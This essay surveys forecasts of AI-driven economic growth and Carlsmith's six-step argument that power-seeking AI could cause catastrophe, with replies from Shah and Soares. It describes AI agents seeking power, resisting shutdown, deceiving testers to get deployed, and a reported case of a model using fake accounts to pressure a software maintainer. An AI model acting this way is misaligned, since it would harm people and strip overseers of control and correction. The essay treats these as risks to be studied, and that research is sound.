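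Jones's stronger argument was about bottlenecks. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices collapse and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Farming has gone from about half of American output to a couple of percent, even though one farmer with a combine harvester has brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year, yet overall growth hasn't accelerated. The things people still want but can't produce more cheaply hold the economy back. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, for example, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Faster travel would take a new kind of vehicle, and inventing one may require slow experiments that more thinking can't replace.

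Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, bottlenecks would limit the rise in income per person to 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold increase for the same case. The standard formula multiplies output by (1/2)^(1/ρ), where ρ describes how easily one task can substitute for another. Davidson used ρ = −1/2, which gives 4. To get a 50% rise, ρ would have to be about −1.7, which means that tasks are much poorer substitutes.

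Even Davidson's figure, a fourfold gain, would sustain growth of 30% a year for only a little over five years. He thought the AI systems might by then have moved on to something else people value, such as construction robots or drugs that greatly extend life. The dispute therefore depends again on whether AI can automate nearly everything, including invention.

Jones also expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist being replaced. Davidson agreed that this could cause long delays, but argued that if even one region allowed full automation, it would outgrow the rest until others copied it or it dominated the world economy. Davidson had also suggested that AI could produce a hundredfold gain just by raising everyone's consumption to that of people who now spend $1 million a year. Jones answered that poor countries fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption,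 conflict or weak property rights, and that he had seen no argument for how AI would fix these problems.

By the end, Jones and Davidson were closer than their opening positions suggest. Jones thought 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for a sustained one, and Davidson agreed that such growth is harder to believe the longer it has to last. Growth of 30% a year for a century would make people about 250 billion times richer.

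### Looking for a speed-up

Roodman's smooth curve projects that gross world product will grow by about 9% in 2026, roughly three times the average since 1900. Even growth that fast wouldn't prove that AI was doing people's work, because building a data centre adds to output even if the AI inside makes nobody more productive.

Productivity is therefore the better test. When Jones wrote his review, American productivity growth seemed, if anything, to be slowing, despite the internet, smartphones and machine learning.

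That doesn't refute Davidson, whose conclusion applies to AI that can replace workers in general. But the absence of any speed-up was some evidence that such AI was not approaching rapidly. As Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes, growth models typically predict that growth will start to accelerate before automation is complete, if automation is proceeding faster than in the past.

### Counting failed years

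In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has yet built AI that can replace workers (AGI). Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

One answer comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After *n* real failures, the chance of success next year is 1/(*n* + 2). This gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

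Davidson kept the one imaginary success and added more imaginary failures. If the first year's chance of success is *p*, the imaginary record must contain one success in 1/*p* trials. (Formally, this is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1/*p* − 1.) Each failed year adds one trial and no success, so after *n* failed years:

chance of success next year = 1 / (*n* + 1/*p*)

His central value for *p* was 1/300. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. This simplifies to 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

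The 64 failures have little effect here, lowering the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The result depends almost entirely on *p*, for which Davidson had only weak evidence. He looked at how long comparable efforts had taken, including 11 ambitious technologies that scientists had deliberately set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. A *p* of 1/300 is much more pessimistic, giving even odds only after 299 years, but his list left out the many projects that failed. He considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable.

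Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far, or as a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. A doubling of either quantity counts as about 70 trials, however long it takes. He expected both to grow quickly, so many trials would occur before 2036.

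| One trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation for the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He gave each version a starting weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted average of the central figures is 8.1%. The full calculation also allows for a later start to serious research and shifts weight towards the versions that made past failure less surprising. It gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5 to 35%).

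Commenting on Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, a reader defended Laplace's rule and pointed out that the researchers of 1956 were very optimistic. Davidson replied that more optimism at the start can produce a more pessimistic forecast now. Suppose someone starts out 20% sure that AGI is impossible and 80% sure of Laplace's rule. The rule made early success so likely that 64 years of failure count heavily against it, leaving the person over 90% sure that AGI is impossible, with less than a 2% chance of AGI by 2036. If the first-year chance is 1% instead of Laplace's 50%, the forecast rises to 6.3%.

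Epoch's *literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* rated Davidson's model the best of those that ignore the details of AI. Davidson warned in 2021 that his near-term probabilities were too high, because AI systems were still far from AGI. Ignoring the details now makes the probabilities too low. If the six years since then count as failures, the calendar version lowers the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, however much the systems have improved. The forecast is best used as a starting point, but it does show that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI soon.

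### How much evidence such claims need

Shah returned to these reports in AN #166, when he summarized Karnofsky's "most important century" series. Karnofsky uses them to argue that AI may bring explosive growth this century. He considers whether such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and answers that the alternatives are extraordinary too. Even if humanity takes 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy, he argues, the present is still a very unusual period in a history of billions of years. To be nearly certain that this spread will never happen, we would need strong knowledge of what will prevent it.

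Ordinary growth can't last either. According to the summary, 8,200 years of growth at 2% a year would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the universe. This is slightly off. Output would grow by a factor of about 3 × 10⁷⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in our galaxy but far less than the 10⁸⁰ or so in the observable universe. It would take about 9,300 years to reach that number, but this hardly changes the argument. This century is still one of fewer than 100 that can have growth of 2% or more.

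Shah especially liked this argument because it needs no controversial assumptions about AI. Claims about AGI had made him uneasy because they were so grand, and he now felt significantly more comfortable with them. He was still somewhat uneasy, because living so early in a history that could last billions of years might instead suggest that we are in a simulation, or that something will almost certainly wipe us out. The argument lowers the burden of proof for a forecast like Davidson's. But it would apply equally to a century in which growth faded away, so the evidence that AI will cause growth to explode still has to come from the growth models and from AI itself.

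## Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could end in catastrophe

In the report that led AN #170, the issue of 8 December 2021, Carlsmith worried that companies would build very capable AI agents with faulty objectives, that these agents would gather power because power helps with almost any objective, and that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. This differs from an ordinary industrial accident because the agents could resist attempts to stop them. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

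Carlsmith restricted the argument to *APS systems*, which stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what it could gain from power over people. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), Shah pointed out that the planning condition is very broad, since human thinking satisfies it even though the brain probably isn't just running a planning algorithm.

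A system is *PS-misaligned* (PS for power-seeking) if problems with its objectives would make it seek power in unintended ways on some inputs. It is *practically* PS-misaligned if it will receive such inputs. A system that would take over a bank's computers only in circumstances that never arise is PS-misaligned but harmless.

Developers would try to prevent all this, of course. Carlsmith considered seven ways of doing so and thought that each looked hard:

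- Give the system the right objectives. Nobody knows how to specify an objective that captures what people want (outer alignment), or how to make sure that training produces a system with that objective (inner alignment).
- Settle for safer objectives, such as ones that concern only the near future. Nobody knows how to do this either, and long-range planning is useful.
- Build only specialised systems. General ones are worth more, and some specialised ones would be dangerous anyway.
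- Stop the system from becoming more capable. Developers would have to foresee every way it could improve, and customers want systems that learn from experience.
- Keep it in situations where it won't seek power. This gets harder as systems improve, because a more capable system has more options.
- Demand strong evidence of safety before deployment. The system might seek power during training, and there are many incentives to release it early, even after warnings.
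- Correct it after deployment. People would need at least as much power as the system, and a correction that works now also has to work on its more capable successors.

Four of the seven remedies require developers to give up long-range planning, generality, learning on the job or early release. All of these are profitable, so a developer who gives them up falls behind one who doesn't. The four remedies are therefore likely to fail together, but a law or treaty that changed the incentives would help all of them. Developers can also combine remedies, and several imperfect ones might be enough for systems not far beyond human ability.

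### Six claims and a product

Carlsmith broke the argument into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
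| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This continues until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures matter most. If both were 80%, the total would be about 21%.

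Carlsmith gave claim 3 a low probability because it compares the difficulty of building a fully aligned system with that of building a dangerous one that people would still use. He expected the first to be very hard, but he was less sure that a dangerous system would pass for a safe one. A system could hide its flaws by deceiving its testers, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it. He thought ordinary testing would reveal many other problems. To show why people might use a system they had doubts about, he imagined genetically engineered chimpanzees, much cleverer than humans, who would design vaccines in return for food. In a pandemic somebody would use them, even knowing that they might seize power given the chance.

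The probability of claim 5 is low because a trillion dollars is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and the world might still respond effectively after such a loss.

Carlsmith treats 5% as a lower bound because a catastrophe doesn't need all six claims to be true. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. A system that doesn't meet the APS definition might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure also leaves out anything after 2070 and disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

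But 5% is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right, and Carlsmith was far from sure of them. The product ranged from about 0.1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warned that he and most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it.

### Shah's 3%, then 4%

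Shah called the report a "great investigation" of the usual argument. He entered his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided he had set claim 4 too low and raised his overall estimate to about 4%. If he left the other five claims unchanged, he must have raised claim 4 by about a third, for example from 45% to 60%. He attributed the remaining difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's to his greater optimism about the remedies, and thought it tiny compared with how uncertain they both were. His optimism fits his earlier view that companies would have to solve alignment before they could deploy transformative systems profitably.

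Shah deserves credit for reaching his answer without looking at Carlsmith's, so it can't simply be Carlsmith's number with a small adjustment. It shows that an informed reader who accepts the six claims as the right way to divide the question can arrive at a percentage in the low single digits.

The agreement between the two estimates shows much less about whether the true risk is near 5%. Shah had commented on an earlier stage of the report, so the estimates aren't fully independent. He also used Carlsmith's claims, in Carlsmith's order, so any bias in that structure would affect both estimates. The newsletter reports only Shah's total, and a comparison of all six numbers would have been far more informative. Two people can reach 4% and 5% while disagreeing about almost every step, since a higher chance of APS systems by 2070 can cancel out a lower chance that they escape control. Shah's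 median date for transformative AI was about 2055, so he may well have put claim 1 above 65%.

### Soares's reply

In the same issue, Shah summarized a reply by Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that had long warned about AI. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report as clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought 5% was much too low. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three claims, to which Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. Shah's summary conveys that Soares was more worried but omits the 77% figure, which is about fifteen times Carlsmith's.

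Soares expected AI sooner than Carlsmith did. He said that fifteen years earlier, people had argued AI was far off because it couldn't do things like recognise images or play Go. AI could now do those things, and nobody could name equally specific obstacles that remained. Carlsmith replied that researchers may not understand intelligence well enough to know what the obstacles are. Soares did expect AI to become good at programming and theorem proving only just before full AGI. AI systems now do both well, so Carlsmith's 65% for claim 1 looks too low, whether or not Soares was right about how soon AGI would follow.

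They also disagreed about alignment. Soares thought alignment could fail without being extraordinarily hard, if it couldn't be finished between the time one team had a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deployed one. He expected that if developers caught a system planning to kill everyone, they would retrain it until the plans stopped appearing, which might remove only the visible signs. Carlsmith thought such a discovery would cause much more alarm. He also expected years of work with less capable systems, during which researchers would learn from real failures and developers could extend or withdraw a system's powers step by step.

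If AI systems' abilities grow from manageable to overwhelming in a few weeks, people won't have time to gain the experience Carlsmith was counting on.

The same issue determines whether there will be useful warning shots, failures serious enough to alarm people but not to end civilization. Soares thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also expected the world to waste any warning it did get. COVID-19 had cost some $10 trillion, and governments still hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

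Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters, had turned people against nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares accepted that this might change minds but thought such a near miss very unlikely. Carlsmith was also considering changing claim 5, because a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to go further. Doubling claim 5 to 80% alone would bring his total to just over 10%.

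### Does splitting an argument make the answer too low?

Soares also objected to the method of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. People tend to give each step something near 50% because they like to sound reasonably uncertain. Six steps at 50% multiply to about 1.6%, and three to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected the number of steps. MIRI researchers call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

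Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires six failures, and that the world is equally likely to handle AI competently or incompetently. Each failure has a 10% chance in a competent world and a 90% chance in an incompetent one, independent of the other failures. The overall chance of each failure is then 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the true probability of catastrophe is about 27%, nearly all of it from the incompetent world (0.5 × 0.9⁶).

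Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one takes the earlier failures into account. Anyone who learns that the first failure has happened should suspect that the world is incompetent, and raise the chance of the second from 50% to 82%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third rises to 89%. Using 50% at every step gives an answer that is too low by a factor of about three for three failures and 17 for six.

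Carlsmith had listed this danger in his report. He replied to Soares that some arguments really do have many independent parts. For example, you should multiply the probabilities if somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought the AI argument had at least two or three separate parts, since the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AI arrives. His three-claim version also came out at about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%), although assigning 50% to each claim by reflex would have given 12.5%. This is a weak check because he admitted that he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six claims.

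Soares suggested also multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. He was right, but the same objection applies to his own argument, because a catastrophe doesn't require all six of his claims to be true.

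The charge describes a real source of error, but it explains only part of the disagreement. Soares also tried the six-claim version and got 69%, eight points lower than his 77% for three claims. He and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart on either version, mostly because they had different beliefs about AI and how people would respond to it. The bias may be larger for someone whose probabilities are closer to 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, said in a comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his six numbers because of this bias.

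### Carlsmith's later estimates

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave only the new total. Greater confidence that APS systems are coming can't explain the whole increase, because setting claim 1 to 100% and leaving the other claims unchanged gives only 8%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later claims, or about scenarios the claims don't cover.

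In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith argued that people with consistent beliefs should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. By that standard, in April 2021 he should have seen at most a 50% chance that his estimate would ever double to 10%, and it passed 10% within 13 months. One such change proves little about whether his beliefs were consistent, but he admitted that new AI systems had repeatedly surprised him at a gut level when, given what he already believed, they shouldn't have. He said he now gave less weight to his instinctive scepticism.

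Carlsmith was still worried in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) put the probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future in the double digits. He gave no deadline, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the one for 2070. He also thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

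Carlsmith has since argued for preparing to slow AI down, which would ease the commercial pressure that undermines many of the seven remedies. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he gives the example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. If one builds it first, the risk of extinction is 50% or 60%, depending on which country it is, but if both hold back, the risk is 10%. Each may then prefer to go slowly as long as the other does. This makes an agreement easier to reach than people often assume, though not if one government doesn't believe in the risk.

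Some small warning shots have now happened. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* mentions two hacks. In one, Anthropic's model Mythos used fake accounts to pressure a person who approves changes to a software project. The other involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Both fit Carlsmith's expectation that weaker systems would misbehave in ways people could notice. But some observers see this behaviour as closer to addiction than to deep misalignment, and if they are right, it is poor evidence that AI systems seek power for their own long-term ends. The damage was far below a trillion dollars, so Soares's doubt about large warning shots remains untested. His prediction that people would ignore warnings looks a little too strong, at least for people inside the companies. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as believing that no lab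 has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns, which would test Soares's prediction much better than statements of concern do.
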